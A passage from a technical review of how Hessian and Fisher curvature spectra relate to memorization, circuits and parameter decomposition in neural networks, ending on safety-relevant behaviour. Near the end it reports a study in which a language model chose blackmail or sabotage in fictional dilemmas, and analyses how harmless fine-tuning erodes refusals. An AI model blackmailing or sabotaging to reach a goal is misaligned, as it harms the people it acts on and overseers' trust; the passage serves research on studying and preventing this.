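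The result depended on which images were used to compute the Fisher matrix. With only correctly labelled images, the whole network began to ignore the wrong labels when projected onto its top directions, but still performed the real task. With a sample of the full training set, the projection no longer separated the two behaviours across the whole network, and some separation remained only in individual layers. In both cases, the matrix for the whole network left out interactions between layers.

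Differences in confidence could be part of the reason, since less certain predictions contribute more to the Fisher matrix. If the network gives correct labels a probability of 0.999 and memorized wrong labels 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 for the correct labels and 0.01 for the wrong ones. With equal gradients, the 10% of images with wrong labels would then supply about 52% of the curvature, so averaging over all the images would not make their contribution small.

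Ranking directions across layers is also a problem because the ranking depends on how the layers are scaled. In ResNet-20, batch normalization follows each convolutional layer, so doubling such a layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but divides its curvatures by four.

The need for clean data also limits the method's use, because a researcher who already knows which examples are clean has much less need of a spectrum to find the memorized ones. New photographs might work instead, since the network cannot have memorized labels for images it has never seen. But the network would also be less confident on them, which would change the weighting again. Merullo and colleagues edited an image classifier with the same share of wrong labels, and computed its curvature from 10,000 ordinary training images. They succeeded in two selected layers, which fits the finding that separation can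 hold in single layers when it fails across the network.

### In-context regression

The third setting is the regression task described earlier, in which a small transformer receives pairs (x, y) governed by a hidden vector w. Each x has five components and the pairs contain no noise, so five pairs determine w. A network with a general procedure could therefore solve the task for any w from the 20 pairs it receives. A network that has memorized the training vectors only needs to identify which one applies, usually from a single pair.

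Transformers trained on a small set of vectors first improved on new vectors, then got worse as they overfitted. Bernstein and colleagues projected one component of the overfitted networks at a time. In the second block's MLP, keeping only the top directions improved predictions for new vectors and worsened them for memorized ones. The improvement closed about half the gap to the best performance reached earlier in training. Projecting any attention layer or either of the other two MLPs worsened predictions for both new and memorized vectors.

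General damage does not easily explain the improvement on new vectors. The network must have retained part of its general procedure, and the memorized solutions must have interfered with it. Because a memorized w applies to many different lists of pairs, the edit removed something closer to a narrow skill than to a stored answer.

A successful edit to one layer doesn't show that the layer contains the whole memory. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits of two-layer transformers that had memorized a set of random processes. The memorizing circuit needed the attention and MLP parts of both layers. It first built a representation of which process had generated the sequence, then used it to adjust the prediction, so breaking either stage would stop recall. The MLP in the simplified model of *Differential learning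 kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) instead receives only the final item, while attention handles the context, so the model's design partly determines where memorization can occur.

Results for image classifiers also depend on the test. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* finds memorization mainly in the deeper layers, with the early ones hardly affected. In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, replacing early layers with ones trained without label noise sharply reduced memorization, although deeper layers still played the dominant role. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset single layers and retrained them only on correctly labelled examples. The networks often still gave the mislabelled images their memorized labels, so the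 remaining layers must have held that information. The first-layer separation for noise images may therefore show where an edit can block the memory rather than where the network stores it.

### Which images supply the curvature

A projection shows what fails when part of the weights is missing. Bernstein and colleagues also measured participation ratios, which show which images' outputs are sensitive to each direction. They measured these for the first layer in both image settings and calculated separate ratios for the memorized and ordinary images.

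If a group supplies a fraction t of the curvature along an eigenvector, its restricted ratio is t² times the full ratio. A group that supplies 10% of the curvature therefore has a restricted ratio of 0.01 times the full ratio, and the group that supplies the other 90% has one of 0.81 times the full ratio. The absolute sizes of the two groups' restricted ratios are not very informative, but if their relative size changes from one end of the spectrum to the other, the groups' shares of the curvature have changed.

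With noise images, the full participation ratio fell roughly tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Real images dominated the top directions, and the noise images contributed mainly at the bottom. The averaging argument predicts this pattern, but differences in pixel statistics could also produce it.

With wrong labels, the pattern disappeared. Correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across the entire spectrum. For example, if the wrongly labelled images supplied 15% of the curvature along the sharpest direction, they also supplied about 15% along the flattest. Knowing how sharp or flat a direction is would therefore not help a researcher judge how likely it is to serve the memorized labels.

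This result counts against using an eigenvalue to judge whether a behaviour is shared, because these networks contain behaviours known to differ in that respect. Features common to many photographs can give the correct labels, but no general rule gives the wrong ones. If sharp directions belonged to mechanisms used for many images and flat directions to memories of single images, the wrongly labelled images should have supplied more of the curvature towards the bottom of the spectrum. They did not, and errors in K-FAC cannot explain this because the matrices were exact.

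The constant ratio doesn't show that flat directions are widely shared. Correctly labelled photographs also have individual details, so both groups could have private directions at every level of the spectrum. The ratio also concerns only the first layer, which detects edges and colours that matter whatever a photograph's label. The Fisher matrix depends on a memorized label only through the network's prediction, so a mislabelled cat photograph may contribute in much the same way as a correctly labelled one.

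Timing may also matter. Bernstein and colleagues measured fully trained networks, and the last-layer signal that Bathula and Joshi found had faded by that stage. Even at its peak, the signal did not always involve new directions. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, only 8% of the variation from wrongly labelled images lay outside the span of the gradients from correctly labelled ones. For a small convolutional network, the figure was zero. The figure rose to 59% on CIFAR-100, where the last layer has ten times as many weights, so a sample of similar size leaves far more directions unused.

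Memorized answers can also depend on the general mechanism they contradict. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. In the finished model, a readout of the activations after an intermediate layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the readout almost always gave the memorized digit.

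In a second task, the model had to combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that person has a crush on. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the model became substantially worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized, even though it could have memorized them without working out who the mentor was. The circuits for correct answers appeared to be subsets of those for memorized ones. If an image classifier memorizes in this way, a wrongly labelled photograph will have high curvature along both the shared directions and any that are specific to it, and deleting the specific ones could restore the correct label.

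### Removing one example's sharp directions

Bernstein and colleagues then reversed the edit. They computed the Fisher matrix for a single image, deleted the weights' components along the matrix's sharpest directions, and tested the network again. With ten classes, a single image's matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so deleting the components along all nine directions removes every component that affects the network's prediction for that image to first order.

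Real photographs were more likely than noise images to keep their classification after their own sharp directions were deleted, and the gap widened as more directions were deleted. In the network with wrong labels, correctly labelled images were also more likely to keep their classification than wrongly labelled ones. After the deletion, the network gave wrongly labelled images their true labels more often than their assigned ones. The share of these images that recovered their true labels first rose and then fell as more directions were deleted, as would happen if a small deletion disrupted the memory and a larger one began to damage the features needed for the right answer.

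How much deleting these directions affects the rest of the data shows how specific they were to the memorized data. The table gives average accuracies after deleting nine directions.

| Network | Source of the deleted directions | New photographs classified correctly | Memorized images given their assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|
| With noise images | None | 84.3% | 100% |
| With noise images | One real image | 83.1% | 99.9% |
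| With noise images | One noise image | 83.4% | 75.6% |
| With wrong labels | None | 73.4% | 100% |
| With wrong labels | One correctly labelled image | 72.3% | 99.8% |
| With wrong labels | One wrongly labelled image | 72.4% | 99.8% |

Deleting one noise image's directions caused the network to forget roughly 120 of the 500 noise images, so these images shared sensitive directions even though the network had to memorize each one separately. The averaging argument assumes that memorized examples have their own directions. That assumption fails here, in the setting where the spectrum best separates memorized images from real ones.

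The wrongly labelled images fit the assumption better, because deleting one image's directions left nearly all the other memorized labels intact. But deleting a correctly labelled image's directions did just as little damage to the memorized labels and to other photographs. In this network, an image's sharp directions were similarly private whether its label was right or wrong, which is consistent with the constant ratio across the spectrum.

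### The barcode model

To show how deleting directions can improve predictions, Bernstein and colleagues analyse a linear model with two kinds of input feature. The r informative features have the form μᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is randomly +1 or −1 and μᵢ sets the feature's strength. The correct label has r components, aᵢuᵢ, so the informative features determine it exactly. The d barcode features are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. They carry no information about the label, but the model can use them to recognise individual examples because they differ between examples. In the training data, component i of the label has the wrong sign with probability ρᵢ.

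The benefit of deleting the barcode weights after training follows in four steps:

1. Write the training label as (1 − 2ρᵢ)yᵢ + ξᵢ, where yᵢ is the correct label. The first term is a shrunken version of the correct label. The second is noise with mean zero and variance 4ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)aᵢ². Let Σ be the diagonal matrix of these variances.
2. Fit the n training examples by least squares. The informative features account for the shrunken label and use up r of the n available dimensions. The barcode features fit noise in the other n − r. Their weights are B = ΞPZᵀ(ZPZᵀ)⁻¹, where Z holds the barcodes, Ξ holds the label noise and P is the projection onto the remaining n − r dimensions.
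3. Apply the model to a new example with barcode z. Because z is unrelated to the label and to the training data, Bz only adds error. Its expected squared size is the expected sum of the squared entries of B, so deleting B lowers the error by exactly this amount.
4. Average over the label noise, which gives Tr(Σ) times the expected trace of (ZPZᵀ)⁻¹. For Gaussian barcodes, this inverse matrix has mean I/(n − r − d − 1), where I is the d × d identity matrix, whose trace is d.

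The gain from deletion is therefore

Tr(Σ) · d/(n − r − d − 1), provided that n − r > d + 1.

With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 400, deletion lowers the squared error by 0.68 · Tr(Σ). If every aᵢ is 1 and each sign is wrong with probability 0.1, Tr(Σ) is 3.6 and the reduction is about 2.4. The reduction would be 0.11 · Tr(Σ) with 100 barcode features and 10 · Tr(Σ) with 900, because the model can fit far more of the noise when it has almost as many features as examples.

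This calculation assumes that the researcher can identify the barcode weights. A projection has to find them from curvature, which for a linear model with squared error is the variance of the features. The true curvature is μᵢ² along an informative feature and 1 along every barcode feature. In a finite sample, an informative feature produces a separate eigenvalue only if

μᵢ² > 1 + √(d/(n − r)).

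This is the detection threshold from random matrix theory, which is 1.64 with the numbers above. A useful feature with variance 1.5 is below this threshold, so its eigenvector would mix with those of the barcode features. Cutting off the low end of the spectrum would then remove part of that feature along with the memorized noise.

When all the informative features are above the threshold and separation is clean, the best cut keeps them and discards everything else. When some have merged, the best cut depends on ρ, the fraction of labels with the wrong sign. Suppose that removing all the barcode weights also removes one of the ten informative features. Ignoring smaller effects, losing the feature raises the squared error by 1 − 4ρ², while losing the barcodes lowers it by 27ρ(1 − ρ). If 1% of signs are wrong, the increase is about 1.0 and the decrease 0.27, so the cut does harm. If 10% are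 wrong, the increase is 0.96 and the decrease 2.4, so the cut helps. The two effects cancel when about 3.8% are wrong.

Bernstein and colleagues find the same transition when they vary the cut gradually. At low rates of wrong labels, each additional direction improves the predictions, so the full model is best. At higher rates, the error is lowest at an intermediate cut, which removes much of the fitted noise but keeps most of the useful features that have mixed with it.

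Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, obtain a related result by discarding features before training. In the simplest case, when there are fewer remaining features than examples, the error relative to the noise variance is

[(1 − η)SNR + qγ]/(1 − qγ),

where q is the fraction of features kept, η is the fraction of the signal they carry, γ is the original number of features per example and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. One of their cases has γ = 0.75, SNR = 4 and coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. The formula then gives:

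| Features kept | Relative error |
|---|---|
| All | 3.0 |
| Strongest half | 1.4 |
| Strongest tenth | 3.2 |
| Random half | 3.8 |
| Weakest half | 6.2 |

All the features in this calculation have the same variance, so the curvature is the same along each and can't guide the choice. The cut works because it ranks features by how well they predict the label. In the barcode model, curvature is a good guide only when the informative features have a larger variance than the barcodes. If an informative feature had μᵢ² = 0.5, its direction would be flatter than the barcode directions, and a projection would tend to delete it first. Flatness also doesn't depend on the model having memorized anything. With unlimited data, the barcode weights shrink to zero, but the curvature along them remains 1.

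### What small networks leave untested

Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation between layers may change qualitatively in larger models. Their transformers have three blocks with internal vectors of 32 numbers, and their image classifiers have less than a ten-thousandth as many weights as the 7-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier. A larger layer could have more room for each memorized example to have its own direction, but it could also contain a greater number of useful features that are too weak to separate from the bulk.

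The classifiers also saw every planted example 200 times, once per pass through the data. Language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, while some passages recur thousands of times. These experiments did not vary how often an example appeared, so they cannot show how repetition changes where a memorized example falls in the spectrum. The memorized labels were arbitrary, whereas a memorized sentence shares its grammar and words with other text, and a memorized fact can support many different answers. Bernstein and colleagues note that semantic or compositional content, or content spread over many examples, may be memorized differently.

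Each exact matrix covers a single layer and omits interactions between layers, so even in ResNet-20 these matrices could miss a memory that depends on coordinated changes in several layers. Testing this in a language model would require passages known to be memorized, planted at controlled frequencies, and products of the full Fisher matrix with chosen weight changes. The small language models that Sakarvadia and colleagues trained on deliberately altered passages would be a natural place to start.

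## From Hessian directions to circuits

Knowing that a behaviour depends on flat or sharp directions doesn't identify the circuit behind it. For each eigenvector to match one circuit, each circuit would have to occupy a single direction in weight space, at right angles to the others and with a clearly different curvature. Trained networks are unlikely to meet all these conditions, and even when they do, the curvatures depend on how the weights are scaled.

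### Overlapping circuits and nearly equal eigenvalues

The Hessian's eigenvectors are orthogonal whatever the network has learned, but the directions of its circuits may not be. Suppose half of the inputs use a circuit with direction a and the other half use one with direction b, where a and b are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. If each circuit has curvature 1 on its own inputs, the population matrix is ½aaᵀ + ½bbᵀ. Its eigenvectors lie along a + b and a − b rather than along a or b, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25.

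Neither eigenvector matches a circuit, and one is three times as sharp as the other even though the circuits are equally sharp and equally common. Each circuit serves only half of the inputs, but every input contributes the same curvature to a given eigenvector, so both eigenvectors have a participation ratio of 1.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, call overlap between circuits "circuit superposition" and expect it in real networks. An N-dimensional space can hold only N mutually orthogonal directions but far more nearly orthogonal ones, so a network can hold more circuits if they overlap slightly.

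Even orthogonal circuits can be impossible to identify from the Hessian's eigenvectors. If a and b were orthogonal, both would have eigenvalue ½, so a computer could return a + b and a − b instead, as with the equally sharp private directions discussed earlier.

When eigenvalues are merely close, the amount of mixing depends on the gap between them. Suppose the curvatures along a and b are ½ + δ and ½, and a slight interaction between the circuits puts ε in the off-diagonal entries. The eigenvectors then rotate away from a and b by an angle φ, where

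tan 2φ = 2ε/δ.

Changing an off-diagonal entry by ε = 0.001 rotates the eigenvectors by about 0.6 degrees if their eigenvalues differ by 0.1, but by 32 degrees if they differ by 0.001. Drawing a different sample of text could easily change the entry by this much. Individual eigenvectors in the bulk, where millions of eigenvalues are close together, are therefore nearly arbitrary mixtures. The space spanned by a group of eigenvectors is more stable, provided a clear gap separates their eigenvalues from the rest. A well-separated outlier is thus a better candidate for a circuit than any single direction in the bulk.

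### Rescaling the weights

In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to argue against the theory that flat minima generalize better. They proved that if the Hessian at a minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is non-zero, rescaling the weights can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs.

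Adding a ReLU to the earlier two-layer network, which has one weight per layer, gives a single neuron with output w₂ReLU(w₁x). If every input is 1 and the weights are positive with w₁w₂ = 1, its Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂², with eigenvector (w₂, w₁).

| w₁ | w₂ | Largest eigenvalue | Share of the eigenvector's squared length on w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.01% |
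| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 99.99% |

All three networks compute the same function, but a researcher who used the eigenvector to locate the computation would place it almost entirely in the second layer of one network and almost entirely in the first layer of another.

Rescaling can also make a rarely used neuron look shared. Suppose we add a second neuron of the same kind, and 99% of inputs activate only the first neuron while 1% activate only the second. With all weights equal to 1, their curvatures are 1.98 and 0.02. Rescaling the second neuron with α = 20 raises its curvature to 4, about twice that of the first. Its participation ratio stays at 0.01, so in this example that measure still shows that the neuron is rarely used.

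However, training does not choose α at random. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) replies to Dinh and colleagues that rescaling the weights without rescaling the penalty on large weights changes the model. In the one-neuron example, the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes, happens to equal the largest eigenvalue, so weight decay favours the balanced solution. If both neurons in the two-neuron example are balanced, the common one is again the sharper. Dinh and colleagues' objection shows that the function a network computes does not determine its Hessian spectrum, but the spectrum may still be informative about networks trained in the ordinary way.

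Some properties also stay the same under rescaling. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that rescaling a two-layer ReLU classifier changed the spectrum, but the top eigenvectors kept their connection to the boundary between classes. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian and argues that it stays the same when whole layers are rescaled. The measure is a single number for the entire network, so it cannot rank directions.

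An attention head's weights can vary even more freely without changing what the network computes. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in their work on degeneracy that only the product of a head's value and output matrices matters, so many pairs of matrices implement the same head.

### One direction for several circuits

Suppose one circuit reads an input direction v₁, another reads v₂, and both write to the same output direction u. Together they contribute uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ to the weight matrix. This contribution has rank one, so we can't tell from its structure that it contains two circuits.

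In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a language model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along the piece's input direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way. Curvature is the same for a step in either direction, and it sums the contributions of both groups of inputs, so such a direction would look more widely shared than either of the computations it serves.

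### Separating digits from patterns

If a researcher knows which inputs require each circuit, computing one Hessian per group of inputs can help separate the circuits. Two researchers tried this in 2023 on a small image classifier that could solve its task in two ways. They generated random 6 × 6 black-and-white patterns, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged them to the size of a handwritten digit image. They then averaged each digit image, pixel by pixel, with a pattern with the same label.

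A network trained only on these mixed images classified about 95% of them correctly. When shown digits or patterns alone, it classified more than half of each correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The network had therefore learned to use both clues, even though one would have been enough. For the remaining tests, the researchers used a version that extra pretraining had made accurate on each kind alone.

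To damage one ability and spare the other, they changed the weights by

Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v.

v is a top Hessian eigenvector for the images whose classification the step is meant to damage. The rows of V are the top eigenvectors for the images it is meant to protect, and t is the step size. VᵀVv is the part of v that lies in the space spanned by the rows of V. The formula subtracts this part, so the step follows only the remainder of v.

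The formula works even if the circuits overlap. In the example with a and b at 60 degrees, if a is the direction to damage and b is the one to protect, subtracting the overlap leaves a − ½b. Under the quadratic approximation, adding t times this vector to the weights raises the loss on the first circuit's inputs by about 0.28t² and leaves the loss on the second circuit's inputs unchanged. The formula gives the zero vector only when a lies entirely within the protected space.

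In the classifier, this step raised the loss on digits while the loss on patterns stayed low, and it was also possible to raise the loss on patterns while keeping the loss on digits low. The researchers concluded that the network had independent circuits for the two abilities, at least as far as they could tell from the top eigenvectors. The extra pretraining on separate datasets may have made the circuits more independent, although a quick look at the network trained only on mixed images suggested similar behaviour.

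The researchers also wanted to find the circuits without separate datasets. They reported that they could not simply divide the eigenvalues of the combined loss into a digit group and a pattern group, but they left the explanation for a later post. A simplified calculation shows one way it can fail. On a mixed image, both circuits raise the score for the same label. Suppose the gradient of this score is d + p on every image, where d and p are orthogonal directions of length 1 belonging to the digit and pattern circuits. With curvature 1 in the score, the population matrix is

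(d + p)(d + p)ᵀ,

which has eigenvalue 2 along d + p and 0 along d − p. Strengthening one circuit while weakening the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, which is why d − p is flat. Both eigenvectors are equal mixtures of the two circuits, so no way of sorting the eigenvalues could separate digits from patterns.

To search without separate datasets, the researchers switched to a simpler network that performed modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. This network represents numbers as positions on several circles, with a separate circuit for each circle. Their "sphere search" moved the weights steadily further from the minimum along certain Hessian eigenvectors, which disturbed all the circuits. The circles were still recognisable after the weights had moved 10 units. By 15 units, one circuit had broken, and the researchers could then identify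 its directions.

This search used the Hessian's eigenvectors to choose which directions to push the weights in, and it identified each circuit by its failure, not its eigenvalue. The researchers expected the search to be the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models. Their formula is easier to extend because it needs only a set of inputs for each behaviour, such as safety data and ordinary text.

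### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman and colleagues dropped the requirement that directions be orthogonal. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), starts from the gradient of the difference between the network's outputs on one input and on a second, randomly chosen input. It learns a set of weight directions by training them to reconstruct many such gradients, each from only a few directions. In their experiments, they kept the largest 10% of the coefficients in each batch.

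With the two circuits at 60 degrees, each input's gradient lies along either a or b, so a method that favours using one direction per gradient will recover a and b. The eigenvectors a + b and a − b could also rebuild the gradients, but each gradient would need both.

L3D recovered known circuits in several small networks. One had ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs, and each output was a weighted sum of all the inputs. The circuits for different inputs had to share weights, yet L3D found one direction for each input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. Coefficients calculated from these directions closely matched the true ones, with an r² of 0.92.

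Chrisman and colleagues then applied the method to one attention block in a language model with 8 million weights, trained on children's stories. With 100 directions, the reconstruction error was 40%, so much of the block's behaviour remained unexplained. Many of the directions were still easy to interpret. One, which the method used for 2.3% of the inputs, mainly affected predictions after the word "Thank". Another, used for 41.1% of the inputs, affected how sentences continued after phrases such as "friends in the park".

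These percentages come closer to measuring sharing than eigenvalues do, because they count only how often a direction matters, while eigenvalues also reflect how strongly it matters. They still depend on the cutoff for counting a direction as used. L3D also relies on gradients at the current weights, so it can miss effects that appear only after a larger change. In a small network that squared its inputs, moving the weights far enough along one circuit's direction began to affect the other circuits' outputs, although that circuit's own outputs still changed far more.

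### Decomposing weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) had introduced a method that splits the weights into components that add up to the original network, using as few of them as possible on any input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required too much computation for all but tiny models.

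Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation needed by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. These have the same form as K-FAC's eigenvectors, but they don't have to be orthogonal and their number can exceed the matrix's rank. A small network predicts how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the pieces and the predictions to preserve the original outputs. A separate penalty keeps the predicted importances low.

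A piece with importance 1 must stay intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The amounts are random because two pieces can cancel each other on some input. Removing both would then change nothing, so both might seem unnecessary. Shrinking them by different amounts changes the output, which shows that the network uses them. The method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried.

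The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It adds a penalty on frequently active pieces to discourage merging unrelated circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text, so the average piece was needed at about 2% of positions.

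The model used some pieces far more widely than others. One piece of a query matrix and one of a key matrix, each spread over several attention heads, together directed attention to recent tokens. They mattered at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. Another piece of the same key matrix responded only to line breaks and end-of-text markers. These findings describe shared and narrow machinery directly, without using eigenvalues.

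The number of pieces in use also seems to reflect something about the model. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the standard amount. With transcoders, which approximate a network's layers using a dictionary of sparse features, the number of features in use instead grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

The decomposition is incomplete. Running the model with only the pieces judged important raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. Removing some combinations of pieces judged unimportant also had large effects. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They believe the decomposition can be made much more robust,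 though they don't expect complete robustness.

Widely shared circuits may be the hardest to separate. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter concedes that the method may not yet be able to separate two circuits active on nearly all tokens. The problem resembles the one with equal eigenvalues. If every input needs both circuits, both always have importance 1, and replacing them with two mixtures of the pair adds no penalty.

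Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied transformers in which most weights are zero, and found that between 12% and 31% of the weights could each be given a single short description of what they do in the network.

### Grouping pieces by curvature

A circuit usually needs more than one rank-one piece, so after parameter decomposition, the pieces that belong together must still be grouped. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner used 20 published decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms to test whether curvature helps with this. The test compared grouping by coactivation, which groups pieces that are needed on the same inputs, with grouping by similarity under K-FAC or under a Fisher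 measure of the pieces' effects on the output.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, coactivation scored 0.99, K-FAC 0.25 and the Fisher measure −0.01. However, K-FAC scored 0.80 on the five decompositions made with VPD. Mechanisms in these networks correspond to single input features, which may favour coactivation because it groups pieces by when they are active.

The Fisher measure is predictably weak when two circuits respond to different inputs but push the output in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a sum and a date that both end in "7". In an artificial test where independent mechanisms had the same effect on the output, coactivation scored 0.48 higher than the Fisher measure. But on 27 other artificial decompositions, where coactivation carried no useful signal, the Fisher measure scored 0.36 and coactivation about zero.

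Mayner repeated the comparison on the 67-million-weight language model. Given "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the model should predict "her". Switching on only the relevant groups restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability with groups defined by coactivation, but 0.1% with groups defined by K-FAC. The K-FAC groups disturbed unrelated text less, but they restored less of the behaviour in both families of prompts Mayner tested. Similar curvature therefore does not reliably show that two pieces of a network belong to the same circuit.

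### Measuring overlap between circuits directly

Researchers can also find the circuits for different tasks and count the parts they share. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) did this for six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights each. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, finding information in a prompt and answering science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, and took the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They then removed circuits by setting their activations to zero, and compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. They ran the whole procedure with each of two attribution methods,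 EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts counted | Attribution method | Median share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

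Whether two tasks share a circuit thus depends on the size of the components compared. Different examples of the same task share most of their heads and blocks, but so do unrelated tasks. Few neurons are shared in either case. A limited test with sparse features in one model gave results close to those for neurons.

In one 3-billion-parameter model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both depend on it without using the same computation inside it. Curvature averaged over a whole layer would also fail to show whether two tasks use the same computation.

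Addition was the only task with clearly separate machinery at the level of heads and blocks. Removing the parts that belonged to addition's circuit but not to another task's eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that deleting flat directions damaged arithmetic specifically. The result suggests that part of the machinery for addition is specialised, but it doesn't show whether that machinery is a general procedure or a store of memorized sums.

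Two tasks may use the same components but connect them differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits for different tasks shared many components but few connections. The overlap in connections was often between 0.05 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap can also vary between models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the ten most important attention heads for two tasks and found five in common in GPT2-Large but none in GPT2-XL.

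A weakness of direct measurement is that the results depend heavily on the attribution method. On the same scale, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when Li and Subramani counted heads and blocks. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

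## Where safety-relevant behaviours lie in the spectrum

A language model's refusal of dangerous requests is most useful if it extends to requests its developers did not anticipate. This is more likely if refusal relies on machinery the model uses for many kinds of input than if the model has only learned separate responses to its training examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe both outcomes in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could use blackmail or sabotage to reach a goal. Training on similar dilemmas with carefully written answers cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of training did not improve results on separate audits. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas improved both test and audit results, with much less data. They measured behaviour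 but not curvature, so their results do not show where either kind of training acts in the spectrum.

Two other studies from 2026 do measure the curvature of safety-relevant behaviour. Both find it concentrated in a few directions, but their results differ on whether alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) makes those directions sharp or flat.

### Sensitive directions and the fourth-power law

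In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why fine-tuning a model on a harmless task, such as mathematics, can weaken its refusals. They represent an aligned skill as a set of prompts with the ideal probability of each answer, and assume that the model matches these probabilities exactly before fine-tuning. The damage from a weight change δ is then the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions on those prompts, which is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those prompts alone. The top d eigenvectors of F span what they call the alignment sensitivity subspace.

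A random change to the weights, like the random edits discussed earlier, would rarely do much damage. In a model with n weights, the average damage from a random step of length η is η²Tr(F)/(2n), where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. If harmless fine-tuning damages refusal, its updates must be far from random.

Springer and colleagues explain this with three conditions. Let g be the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, K the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions.

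1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the first update almost avoids the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as the weights move, so ‖F^(1/2)PKg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The proof follows the weights under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

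1. After a short time t, the weights have moved by −tg + ½t²Kg, plus terms of order t³.
2. Along the sensitive directions, the first term is small because of the second condition. The second term contributes at least ½γt², measured in units that already include the curvature.
3. The damage is half the square of this movement, so once the second term dominates, it is at least about ⅛γ²t⁴.

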